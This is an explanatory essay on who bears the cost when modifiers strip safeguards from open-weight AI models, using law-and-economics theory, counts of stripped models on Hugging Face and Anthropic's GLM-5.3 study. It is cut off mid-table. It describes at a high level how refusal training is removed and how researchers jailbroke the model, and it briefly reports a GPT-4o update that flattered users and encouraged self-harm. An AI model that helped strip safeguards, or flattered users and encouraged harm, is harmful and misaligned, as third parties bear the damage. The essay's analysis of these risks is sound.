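# Who Pays for Safety When Downstream Developers Strip Safeguards From Open Weights

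## Safeguards in open-weight models and the economics of who bears their cost

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and change. The original developer, meaning the organisation that trained the model and published its weights, has usually also trained it to refuse certain requests, such as help with malware or a biological weapon. This training is one kind of safeguard, which is anything the original developer does to stop the model from helping with harm. But anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away, producing a stripped model, a modified copy without its built-in safeguards. The developer has paid for protection that this copy no longer has, while whoever removed it paid very little. People harmed by the copy may never have dealt with either of them.

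Economists and legal scholars studied similar problems long before AI, using straying cattle, factory smoke and nuclear power plants as examples. They asked who should bear the cost of preventing harm, who should bear the harm itself, and whether a given answer leaves anyone with a reason to be careful. Most of their reasoning applies to open weights, though some of their remedies are harder to use because models are easy to copy.

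### Hosted models, downloads and safeguards

A large language model's weights are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Anyone with the weights file and suitable hardware can run the model. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. A hospital might fine-tune a model on clinical notes to improve its handling of medical language, but fine-tuning on different data can teach a model to stop refusing requests.

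Most people use AI models that run on a company's servers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that a developer hosting a model this way can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, cut off an account, update the safeguards, investigate abuse or withdraw the model altogether. It can do none of this to a copy that someone has downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company rolled back an update to its hosted GPT-4o model after outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a large public library of AI models.

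The developer's loss of control is also much of what makes open weights useful. People can run a model privately, adapt it to languages that the big companies neglect, audit it without asking permission, and depend less on a few suppliers. The capabilities at stake are considerable, since advanced open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

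How much downloading a model weakens a safeguard depends on where the safeguard sits. External filters are separate programs that check the user's request and the model's draft answer, and can block either. When a company runs the model on its own servers, every request passes through the filters. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but anyone who downloads the model can choose not to run them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* still describes some uses for published filters. They can reduce accidental harm and unsophisticated misuse, and they give businesses that want safe products ready-made parts.

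Refusal training puts the safeguard into the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets the safeguard too. The developer fine-tunes the model on dangerous requests paired with refusals until it refuses similar requests on its own. But the model generally still contains the dangerous knowledge, so a modifier (anyone downstream who changes the published weights, for good reasons or bad) only has to undo the refusal training. According to the UK AI Security Institute, undoing safeguards added by fine-tuning takes dozens of training examples and a few minutes.

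A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and a modifier has to supply the missing knowledge. In joint work with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, the Institute found this over ten times more effective against malicious fine-tuning than defences added after training. This makes safeguards harder to remove, but Casper and colleagues note that a modifier can still undo those of any model with enough fine-tuning on enough data.

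### Why the developer spends too little

An externality is a benefit or harm that falls on people outside a transaction and so does not appear in the accounts of whoever caused it. A built-in safeguard produces a positive externality. The developer pays for staff and computing to filter data, train the model to refuse harmful requests and test the result, and may have to delay the release. Safeguards can also make the model less useful, because a data filter discards harmless documents along with dangerous ones, and a cautious model refuses some legitimate requests. Users annoyed by this can switch to a competitor.

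The developer gets some benefit from making a model safer. A safer model protects its reputation, records of careful work help to show that it behaved reasonably if somebody sues, and business customers prefer a model that won't embarrass them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) analyzes this last motive for a provider that sells access to a hosted model. In one example, a group of travel agencies uses a chatbot that might give customers bad legal advice about cancelled bookings. The agencies will pay more for a safer model, but the provider receives only part of the benefit in fees and may therefore invest too little. The analysis covers everyday errors and paying customers, whereas a developer that offers its weights as a free download doesn't collect even those fees.

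The rest of the benefit goes to strangers who are spared fraud, hacking or fake images of themselves because the model refused to help. These harms can be grave. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The victims are not customers, and developers earn no revenue from protecting them.

Some invented figures show how this skews the decision. Suppose a developer can take four safeguard steps in sequence. Tamper resistance, in the third row, is how much data, computing and skill it takes to remove a safeguard from the weights.

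| Step (invented figures) | Cost to developer | Return to developer | Harm to strangers avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic refusal training | $1 million | $3 million | $4 million |
| Filtering the training data | $2 million | $1 million | $6 million |
| Extra tamper resistance | $4 million | $0.5 million | $5 million |
| A second, stricter round of filtering | $6 million | $0 | $2 million |

A developer that counts only its own costs and gains stops after the first step, because the second costs $2 million and returns it $1 million. The second and third steps are worth taking when everyone's gains are counted. Together they cost $6 million and produce $12.5 million of benefit, so stopping early forgoes a net gain of $6.5 million. The fourth step is not worth taking even by that measure, so the developer's underspending does not mean that more safety is always better.

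The figures in the last column depend heavily on the safeguard staying in place. If modifiers can strip it for very little money, it protects strangers only from people who don't bother to do so. The figures then shrink, and so does the amount that even a wholly public-spirited developer should spend on the safeguard.

Spending figures are scarce, but the public evidence fits the pattern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that AI developers bear only some of the potential cost of the risks they create. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, one (OpenAI's gpt-oss) reported tests of what malicious fine-tuning could achieve, and none mentioned training for tamper resistance. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because developers may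 do work that they don't write up, and the methods may be too immature to justify any spending. Still, Casper and colleagues describe private incentives to develop robust safeguards for frontier open-weight models as limited.

### A standard case

It helps to compare legal rules using one set of facts. Lab A, outside the United States, trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and publishes the weights. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and legislators use the total in a training run as a rough measure of how capable the model is likely to be. B, a modifier, removes the model's refusals using very little computing. C, a host that stores models and distributes them to the public, offers B's copy for download. D downloads the copy and uses it to cause property damage of $50 million in version one and $2 billion in version two. B and D own $100,000 each, while A and C are businesses with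 far more.

These roles are realistic. In *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, a report from a 2024 workshop held by the Partnership on AI and GitHub, Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang identify much the same roles of model provider, adapter, hosting service and user, along with several others. They warn that with so many parties involved, responsibilities can be overlooked.

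B's decision produces a negative externality. Suppose stripping the model costs B $200, B values an unrestricted copy at $5,000, and publishing it adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of the $50 million damage in version one. B gains $4,800, while strangers bear an expected loss of $50,000. B doesn't have to pay for that loss, so B goes ahead. B need not wish anyone harm, since many people dislike refusals for ordinary reasons.

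### Coase: why the parties do not bargain

Economists traditionally held that the party causing the damage should pay for it, be taxed, or be made to relocate. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) objected that this does not always lead to a good result, because protecting the victim harms the party being restrained. Preventing downstream developers from stripping safeguards from open weights would harm many people who do nothing wrong, such as a security researcher who needs a model that will discuss malware.

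Coase's main example is a cattle-raiser whose animals trample a neighbouring farmer's crop. Adding a third steer to a herd of two destroys three more tons of crop, worth $1 a ton. If the law makes the cattle-raiser liable, the third steer costs him an extra $3 in compensation. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer up to $3 to keep the herd at two, and the cattle-raiser gives up that $3 if he keeps the third steer. Either way, the steer has to be worth more than the damage it does, so the herd ends up the same size. Medema (2020) states the modern version, known as the Coase theorem, which says that if people are rational and transactions cost nothing, resources end up being used efficiently, however the law first assigns the rights.

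If bargaining were costless, strangers would buy B off, since they stand to lose $50,000 and B would settle for anything above $4,800. But Coase called costless transactions a very unrealistic assumption. A real bargain requires finding the other party, negotiating, drawing up a contract, and checking that the other side keeps to it. Nearly all of that fails here. The future victims don't know that they will be victims. They can't find B, who may be one pseudonymous account among thousands, and they can't verify that B has deleted every copy. Each of them would also rather let the others pay, a problem that Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, count among the costs of negotiating. Even if they did pay B, another modifier could strip the same weights the next day.

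When bargaining is this expensive, the law's initial assignment of liability largely determines who bears the loss. Coase makes this point himself, although readers often remember only his argument about costless bargaining. At present, where no rule shifts the loss, it stays with whoever the downstream developer harms.

### Calabresi: who can avoid the harm most cheaply

One principle for deciding who should bear the cost comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whose *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) argues that accident law should, among other goals, reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. His *Neologisms Revisited* (2005) describes two ways to do this without finding fault. One is to put the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party best placed to decide whether a precaution is worth its cost. If nobody knows who that is, the loss can go to the "best briber",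 the party that can most easily find the cheapest avoider and pay or persuade it to act.

In the standard case, D is the cheapest avoider because D could have avoided the harm by not causing it. B comes next, for much the same reason. But D and B have only $200,000 between them, so holding them liable would do little to compensate the victims.

Choosing among the parties with money is harder. A can act once, before release, and whatever it builds into the weights is included in every copy. But A has to guess at misuse it cannot see, and its precautions also burden every legitimate user. C can see the copy that B uploaded and take it down, but it must screen an enormous number of models, and a takedown does not affect copies that people already have. Srikumar and colleagues describe a similar division of labour for sexual images made without the subject's consent. Model providers can screen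 the training data, hosts can enforce rules against models tailored to produce such images, and application developers can add detection and reporting.

C is arguably also the best briber, because it deals with both uploaders and downloaders and can set terms for both. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes a similar argument, that commercial distributors, including hosts, cloud providers and firms that sell fine-tuning, should be liable when foreseeable harm follows from missing or defective safeguards. Whether this would reduce harm at a reasonable cost depends on how well a host can tell a stripped model from ordinary fine-tunes, and Casper and colleagues report that platforms struggle to identify models that break their rules. Calabresi later came to think that almost every question of this sort is empirical.

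### Shavell: injurers who cannot pay

Two basic rules decide when a party that causes harm must pay for it. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, and otherwise the victim bears the loss. Under strict liability, it pays however careful it was. The difference matters for A in particular because negligence gives it little reason to ask whether a particular release is worth the risk. If A took reasonable precautions, knowing that people strip models, it owes nothing however many models it releases. Strict liability gives A a reason to weigh the risk of each release, because it must pay for the harm even if it took those precautions.

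Both rules assume that the injurer can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) models an injurer who can't. An injurer with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability like one that creates $30,000, because $30,000 is all it can lose. In the model, the injurer chooses a level of care x, the chance of an accident p(x) falls as care rises, and an accident does damage L. The socially best level of care minimizes x + p(x)L. Under strict liability, a risk-neutral injurer with assets y, less than L, minimizes x + p(x)y instead, so it takes less care, or none if its assets are small enough.

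B is such an injurer. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident, the expected damage in version one is $50,000. But B can lose at most $100,000, so its expected penalty is $100, far less than a gain of $4,800. In version two the expected damage is $2 million, and B's expected penalty is still $100.

Negligence works somewhat better than strict liability here. Suppose B could halve the risk by sharing the copy only with people B knows, at a cost of $60 in time and trouble, and that a court would accept this as reasonable care. Under strict liability, the precaution lowers B's expected penalty from $100 to $50, which is not worth $60. Under negligence, it removes the full $100 penalty, so B takes it. Shavell proves more generally that, under negligence, injurers begin to take proper care even when their assets are smaller than the harm they might do. These incentives depend on someone being able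 to find B and enforce an award. If B is anonymous, or lives in a country whose courts will not enforce the award, B is as judgment-proof as someone too poor to pay, and even the $100 expected penalty falls towards zero.

Shavell reviews the possible remedies, and none of them fits open weights well. The law could require liability insurance, but if insurers cannot observe how careful their customers are, insured injurers lose their reason to take care. It could also require a minimum level of assets. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) points out that both requirements may exclude people with little money from activities they ought to be able to pursue. A student who fine-tunes a model at home is an obvious example. Both would also require someone to check who is downloading. Direct safety regulation and criminal penalties avoid the problem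 of injurers who cannot pay damages, but regulators have to know which precautions to demand, and prosecutors have to find the offender.

The remaining option is to extend liability to another party, as the law does when it makes employers liable for their employees' conduct. Shavell's two conditions are that this party has assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. A has assets at stake, but once the weights are public, it has little control over the injurer's conduct. It does control how it trains the model and whether it publishes the weights, so a rule that makes A pay for B's and D's conduct can work only by influencing those decisions.

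How much A would pay also depends on whether liability is several or joint and several. Under several liability, each responsible party owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victims can collect the whole sum from any one party, which can then try to recover the others' shares. Suppose that in version one a court assigns 10 per cent of the responsibility to A, 40 per cent to B and 50 per cent to D. With several liability, A pays $5 million, B and D pay everything they own, which totals $0.2 million, and the victims receive $5.2 million of their $50 million. With joint and several liability, the victims can recover the full amount, and A ends up paying $49.8 million of it.

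By the same arithmetic, A owes almost $2 billion in version two. If A owns $500 million, then like Shavell's injurer it has every reason to treat a possible $2 billion accident as if it were a $500 million one. Unless A keeps assets in the United States, American victims would need the courts of A's own country to collect even the $500 million.

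## Stripped models on Hugging Face

In the standard case, B removes a model's refusals and C offers the result to the public. Both happen openly on Hugging Face. According to Casper's talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025), searching the site for "uncensored" or "abliterated" brought up about 7,000 models fine-tuned to lack safeguards. "Abliterated" is slang for a model that has lost its ability to refuse. Modifiers presumably put these words in a model's name so that people will find it.

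Other counts are similar. According to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 in July 2026 under three labels, "abliterated", "uncensored" and "heretic". The searches used different words, so they can't show whether the total rose or fell after Casper's talk. NPR's tenfold rise is better evidence of growth because it follows a single label, though some of the rise probably reflects the new label becoming more common.

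These numbers are rough. They count a stripped model several times if people have uploaded it in several file sizes, and they miss any stripped model with an ordinary name. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a 2025 study of 8,608 model pages scraped from Hugging Face, also describes a growing population of stripped models. Stripped models remain a tiny part of the site. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, puts the library at more than 3 million models, of which 6,500 is about 0.2 per cent.

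### What it costs to remove refusals

The cost of stripping a model's safeguards depends heavily on the model's size, and for a small one it is close to nothing. Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that this used to be work for a senior data scientist at a leading lab, but that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it. NPR reports that one automated tool can do it in as little as a few minutes.

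Alice has itself stripped the safeguards from six model families to compare their responses. It describes ordinary models that refuse to explain how to synthesise a drug, and stripped copies that have permanently lost the ability to refuse. Alice tests safeguards for AI developers, so it stands to gain from public worry about them. But its account of the effort required is consistent with the UK AI Security Institute's finding that safeguards added by fine-tuning can be undone in a few minutes.

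Large models cost more to strip, and the most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models.

### Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) examines how well GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai), can attack software and how well its safeguards hold. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote the paper for Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities.

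To measure the first, they had the model write exploits, which are programs that turn a software flaw into a working attack. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) compares their results with those of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had tested the same model two weeks earlier.

| Test | Tester | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts (12%) | 56 of 410 (14%), Claude Mythos Preview |
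| Taking full control of open-source programs, 100 tasks | Anthropic | 4% | 6%, Claude Mythos Preview |
| The same browser benchmark, scored differently | CAISI | 61.1% | 100%, best US model |
| ExploitGym, a second exploit benchmark | CAISI | 9.4% | 44.4%, best US model |

Anthropic had judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier, so it was alarming that a freely downloadable model scored so close to it. GLM-5.3's predecessor had scored zero on the second test. CAISI's browser scores are much higher than Anthropic's because CAISI takes the best of three attempts and gives partial credit, while Anthropic counts only complete exploits. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far, but put it about four months behind the best American models.

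These attacks need little human work. In one session, a smaller version of the model turned a known Chrome flaw into a working exploit chain using 20 minutes of a researcher's attention and eight hours of computing. That run would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

In the second half of the study, GLM-5.3 refused direct requests to attack critical systems, but Anthropic's researchers got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attacks, depending on the approach, with 50 trials of each. The 100 per cent figure comes from a copy that the researchers had stripped of its safeguards themselves. That copy still refused 2 to 12 per cent of a separate set of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90 per cent before stripping, and it did no worse on science questions.

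Making that copy took about 2,200 GPU hours, or roughly $4,400. The researchers estimate that an experienced team would need about $1,200. In the standard case described earlier, B spends $200 on stripping a model and values an unrestricted copy at $5,000. If stripping costs $4,400, B's gain falls from $4,800 to $600, but B still goes ahead.

The $4,400 is an obstacle only for the first person to modify the model. Modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release, and anyone could then download one for free. Users still have to pay to run the model, which needs data-centre hardware, but as Vonk points out, they can rent it.

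Z.ai says it held the weights back for two weeks after launching the model in August 2026 to finish safety evaluation and hardening. Anthropic nevertheless describes the release as lacking meaningful safeguards. Vonk thinks both accounts can be true, since whatever refusals Z.ai built in turned out to be removable. If so, Z.ai bore the burden of a delay that gave other people little protection, and other developers have less reason to delay their own releases.

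Anthropic has a commercial interest here because it sells access to hosted models, does not publish its own weights, and competes with GLM-5.3, which is cheap. Its report also ends by asking governments to test the model's successors. These are reasons to look for outside confirmation, and there is some for the model's abilities. Besides CAISI's results, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular saw GLM-5.3 complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model. The estimated cost of stripping rests on Anthropic's own work, but modified copies appeared so quickly that a low figure is plausible.

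Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, relays Nathan Lambert's objection that, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Lambert, who writes about open models, thinks this weakens the case for banning them. The lack of reported attacks is some evidence against the most urgent warnings, but a month is a short time, and attackers rarely disclose which model they used. The tests cannot show whether an open release adds risk overall, which depends on what attackers could already do without it.

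### Harm from stripped text models

Nobody has a good count of the crimes people commit with stripped text models, because the models run on private computers. The evidence is mostly anecdotes, plus some research on criminal services.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) examines 212 real-world cases of malicious AI services and identifies eight language models behind them. The services wrote phishing emails, built phishing websites and generated exploit code. Some relied on uncensored models, which are often altered versions of legitimate ones. The paper is good evidence that criminals use stripped models, but it doesn't estimate how much money victims lost or how much they would have lost without those models.

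The anecdotes in NPR's report are weaker evidence. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack on a New York building. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted help with scam calls got a recommendation for a tool that removes refusals. Neither case establishes that the model made a difference. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at NCITE, a US counterterrorism research centre, worries less about the information stripped models provide than about the encouragement they give. Hunter has watched them respond cheerfully to talk of building a bomb, and fears the effect on someone who has nobody else to talk to.

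### Abuse imagery and fake nudes

The harm from image models is far better established. Casper and colleagues found that modified open models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse images. Their finding draws partly on the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material online and gets it taken down. They also repeat the foundation's explanation that offenders prefer these models because the models work offline, on the offender's own device, which leaves little chance for anyone to moderate or detect the images.

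Adults are victims too. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) covers a July 2026 investigation by AI Forensics, a European watchdog. The investigation found that seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain request, and that only 3 per cent of tools had any moderation. Often such tools had no safeguard to strip, either because the original developer never built one or because whoever put the tool online left out the external filters.

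Modifiers also add abilities. A small add-on file can teach an image model to reproduce a particular person's face or body, and people share these files much as they share stripped models. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on the site explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities. It also found a model for generating videos of one celebrity, with a description praising a dress from a film released when she was 15. Hugging Face's rules forbid such material.

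The specificity of these files matters for the question of who pays. A file that produces pornography of one named woman has one obvious use and harms an identifiable person, whereas a stripped text model might help with many tasks, most of them legal.

### Who has paid so far

The victims have suffered most, through distress, damaged reputations and the time they spend tracking down copies. They also have the least influence over how anyone builds or distributes a model.

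Public bodies and charities do part of the cleanup. Hotline analysts have to review and report the images. Police have to work out whether the child in a picture is real and needs rescuing, which realistic synthetic images make harder. Taxpayers fund the police work, and membership fees from internet companies provide much of the Internet Watch Foundation's income. None of this spending depends on the decisions of a particular developer or modifier, so it gives them no reason to be more careful.

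Payment companies have had more effect on behaviour. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, stopped accepting models of real people in May 2025, after pressure from the firms that process its card payments. These firms had little direct connection with the harm, but they could push Civitai to act because it could not easily do without them. That makes them a fair example of what Calabresi called the best briber, though they used a threat instead of a payment.

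Deleting models from one host does not keep them off others. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. 404 Media used a list of the deleted models from Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, to find about 5,000 that people had reuploaded to Hugging Face. Hugging Face did not answer repeated requests for comment.

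If those numbers are right, up to a tenth of what Civitai removed moved to a larger host. Civitai gave up traffic and paid for the clean-up, but the clean-up achieved less because a competitor's rules or enforcement were looser. Still, most of the deleted models did not turn up there. Some surely survive elsewhere, but having to look harder probably puts off many casual users.

### Whom the new criminal laws reach

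The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent, including realistic fakes. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms built around users' posts to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

In the standard case, the Act applies to D, if D publishes the image, and to the platform where the image appears. It does not apply to B for making the model or to A for training the original. A victim can have an image taken down, but the takedown duty covers only images, so the model file that produced it can stay online and be used to make another.

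In 2025, the British government added an offence to its Crime and Policing Bill for possessing, making, adapting or supplying an AI tool made or adapted for producing child abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The offence applies to both B and D, and perhaps to C if C knows what a file is for and keeps offering it. It doesn't cover general-purpose image models, so A has little to fear if offenders misuse its model. It also doesn't cover tools for making fake nudes of adults.

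A prison sentence can deter even a judgment-proof modifier, but only if the police can find that person. Hosts are much easier to find.

### Hugging Face's rules

Hugging Face already forbids much of this. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an analysis by a service that tracks companies' terms, describes bans on all sexual material involving minors and on sexual content made without consent. Before uploading anything, users must also take active steps to reduce the risk that others could use it to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terrorist material. Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts.

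As written, the uploader's duty is close to what an economist would want, because it puts the burden on B, who knows what the modification was for, and applies before the harm happens. But the penalty for ignoring it is losing a free account, and B can open another.

Hugging Face decides case by case what to do with models that don't clearly break a rule. ConductAtlas points out that the relevant clause gives no criteria or procedure for these decisions. Some flexibility is reasonable, since nobody can list every future misuse. But people who modify models can't predict which ones Hugging Face will remove, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is applying its own standard.

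Hugging Face's treatment of stripped models has been hard to predict. Stokel-Walker reports that the company removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but left many others up. This may be because the removed model was advertised for a harmful purpose, while a typical stripped model is advertised only as one that won't refuse requests. The code-sharing site GitHub has a similar rule. According to its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*, GitHub bans projects designed for or promoting abuse imagery, violent extremist propaganda or non-consensual sexual images, and it judges each project in context, including how its makers have configured and marketed it.

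Judging an upload by its purpose avoids penalizing a security researcher who shares a stripped model for honest reasons, but it also lets a dishonest uploader easily evade the rule by rewriting the description without changing the model.

Hugging Face has acknowledged some responsibility. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* recognises that a host can amplify harm, and explains that models are difficult to moderate because their possible outputs are so varied and keep changing. *Announcing our new Community Policy* makes consent the central idea, including consent to how the platform's content represents people's identities. That principle works well for a model of a real actress, who either agreed or didn't, but it doesn't help much with a stripped text model, because nobody can ask its eventual victims for consent.

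Reviewing the 6,500 labelled models would take fewer than four people a year, assuming for illustration that a trained reviewer needs an hour per model and works 1,800 hours a year. Reviewing all 3 million models on the site would take nearly 1,700. Cost alone is therefore a weak excuse for leaving the labelled models unexamined. But if Hugging Face removed everything labelled "uncensored", modifiers would soon stop using the label, and finding their models would come closer to requiring a review of the whole site. Casper and colleagues' warning that platforms struggle to identify rule-breaking models would then matter much more than it does now.

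Stricter moderation would leave existing copies in circulation, and people could keep making new ones. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a popular tool for removing safeguards, told NPR about working to keep it available in case platforms such as Hugging Face take stripped models down. A host can at most make stripped models harder to find and less convenient. That could help a lot against child abuse imagery and fake nudes, where many offenders may be unskilled and opportunistic. It would do less against a well-organised criminal group that can strip a model itself.

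### What Nvidia's purchase could change

In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the price at about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue, which implies revenue of roughly $150 million. A business of that size could not pay for the $2 billion of damage in version two of the standard case, but Nvidia easily could.

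In Shavell's terms, this makes the host a better candidate for liability, since it would combine control over distribution with an owner that has a lot to lose. But the law does not ordinarily make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts, so if Hugging Face remains a separate company, victims might be able to collect only from its own assets. A legislator who wanted to rely on Nvidia's wealth would have to make Nvidia liable explicitly, or require the host to carry insurance.

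Nvidia has incentives both to tighten and to loosen moderation on Hugging Face, and it is hard to say which it will do. It is a famous company with large business customers, so it has reason to avoid headlines about deepfake pornography. But its chief executive, Huang, promises that Hugging Face will remain open to every model builder and presents open weights as good for security and the wider economy. Nvidia also sells the chips that people use to run open models, so it profits when more people run them. Stokel-Walker argues that the purchase makes the company's handling of its own policy more pressing.

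### The case for stripped models

Some people need a model that doesn't refuse. Schwartz, whose company warns about stripped models, told NPR that these models help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals. Hunter added that police may use them to simulate possible terrorist attacks. A defender who wants to know whether a flaw is dangerous may have to build the exploit, and a model can't always distinguish this request from an attacker's. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can benefit people securing their systems. Researchers who study how safeguards fail also need weights they can alter.

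Weidmann's broader defence is that a model is a tool for finding and processing information, much like a search engine, and that criminal use is a consequence of its being a tool. Weidmann also objects to a very small group of companies deciding what everyone else may ask, and argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, existing power structures will become permanent.

This argument has some merit, and a person who strips a model to get rid of its refusals usually harms nobody. But it covers only the developer and the user, and critics of stripped models object to the harm done to third parties, such as a woman whose face appears in a fake nude and who had no part in the dispute over who sets the rules. Critics in the security industry have a similar complaint. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, had warned that near-frontier abilities are now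 available to anyone, whatever their intentions, and he told Stokel-Walker that abliterated models were "certainly problematic". Kurtz is not a neutral party either, since CrowdStrike sells protection against cyberattacks.

The defence is fairly strong for a small stripped text model, which may add little to what a search engine can find. It is weaker for a model like GLM-5.3, because a stripped copy can do work that used to require a specialist. It hardly applies to a file whose only function is to make sexual images of a real person, and a host could remove all such files without taking anything from security researchers.

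For the more capable text models, a host could keep stripped copies available but ask downloaders to identify themselves and explain their intended use. This would serve a university laboratory or a security company reasonably well. It would not address Weidmann's complaint that somebody else gets to decide, and it would put off people who want a private model for harmless but embarrassing reasons. The host would also pay for the checks, while most of the benefit would go to strangers.

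## A game-theoretic model of who invests in safety

Most people who modify an open-weight model don't want to remove its safeguards. A company that turns a model into a medical assistant has customers who want the product to be safe, so the company may well add its own safeguards. The original developer and the company then share the work of making the product safe, and each would prefer the other to do more of it.

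*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this relationship as a game, a situation in which each party's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. In the model, a legal safety standard can make products less safe. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in July 2026.

### Two firms and one product

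A general developer, G, trains a model and brings its safety to level b₀. An adapter, D, tailors the model to a particular use and raises its safety to b₁. (This D is an ordinary business, not the D who causes the damage in the standard case.) Buyers pay more for a safer product, so the product earns revenue of r for each unit of final safety. G receives a share d of that revenue, and D receives the rest.

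Each firm's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, which makes each further unit dearer than the one before. The numbers c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety work is for G and for D. Their profits are:

G's profit = d·r·b₁ − c₀·b₀²

D's profit = (1 − d)·r·b₁ − c₁·(b₁ − b₀)²

Measuring safety with a single number is a drastic simplification, since that number has to cover everything from biased answers to physical danger. But the simplification allows the model to be solved exactly.

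G moves first but has to anticipate D, so the solution starts with D's decision and works backwards. One more unit of safety brings D (1 − d)·r in revenue and costs it 2c₁(b₁ − b₀). D keeps adding safety until these are equal, which gives

b₁ = b₀ + (1 − d)·r / (2c₁).

D therefore adds the same amount whatever G has done. G can work this out too, and knows that each unit it contributes will raise the final level by one unit. That unit brings G d·r in revenue and costs it 2c₀b₀, so G stops at

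b₀ = d·r / (2c₀).

### How a legal minimum can lower safety

Suppose r is 2, the firms split revenue evenly (d = 0.5), and c₀ and c₁ are both 0.5. G brings safety to 1 and D raises it to 2. Revenue is 4, so each firm receives 2. Each spends 0.5 on safety and earns 1.5.

Now a law requires D's product to reach a safety level of at least 1.6, which it already exceeds. Before the law, any safety work that G left out was missing from the final product. Now, if G contributes less than 0.6, D has to make up the difference. G can carry on as before and earn 1.5, or it can spend nothing and earn 1.6, which is half the revenue from a product with a safety level of 1.6. G therefore spends nothing.

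D has to supply all 1.6 units, at a cost of 1.28. Its remaining profit of 0.32 is still better than leaving the market and earning nothing. Final safety has fallen from 2 to 1.6. The two firms' combined spending on safety has also risen, from 1 without the law to 1.28, because having one firm supply all the safety is inefficient when costs rise this steeply.

Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring. They prove that every game of this form has some minimum on D that backfires, as long as both firms receive part of the revenue. In the example, minimums between 1.5 and 2 backfire. A minimum below 1.5 changes nothing, because G would earn less if it relied on D. A minimum of 2 or more cannot push safety below its original level unless it drives the firms out of the market. The range that backfires tends to widen as G's share of the revenue grows.

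Yildirim's (2026) headline, *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, is therefore too sweeping. In this model, very weak rules have no effect, and only rules slightly weaker than current practice do harm. But a cautious legislator could easily write such a rule by setting the legal standard slightly below what good firms already do.

A high safety minimum on D alone raises safety but lowers D's earnings. With a minimum of 2.5, G contributes about 0.26, just enough to keep D in the market. G then earns 2.47 and D earns nothing.

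### Minimums on both firms

The table shows what the same formulas give for several legal rules.

| Legal minimum | Safety after G (b₀) | Final safety (b₁) | G earns | D earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
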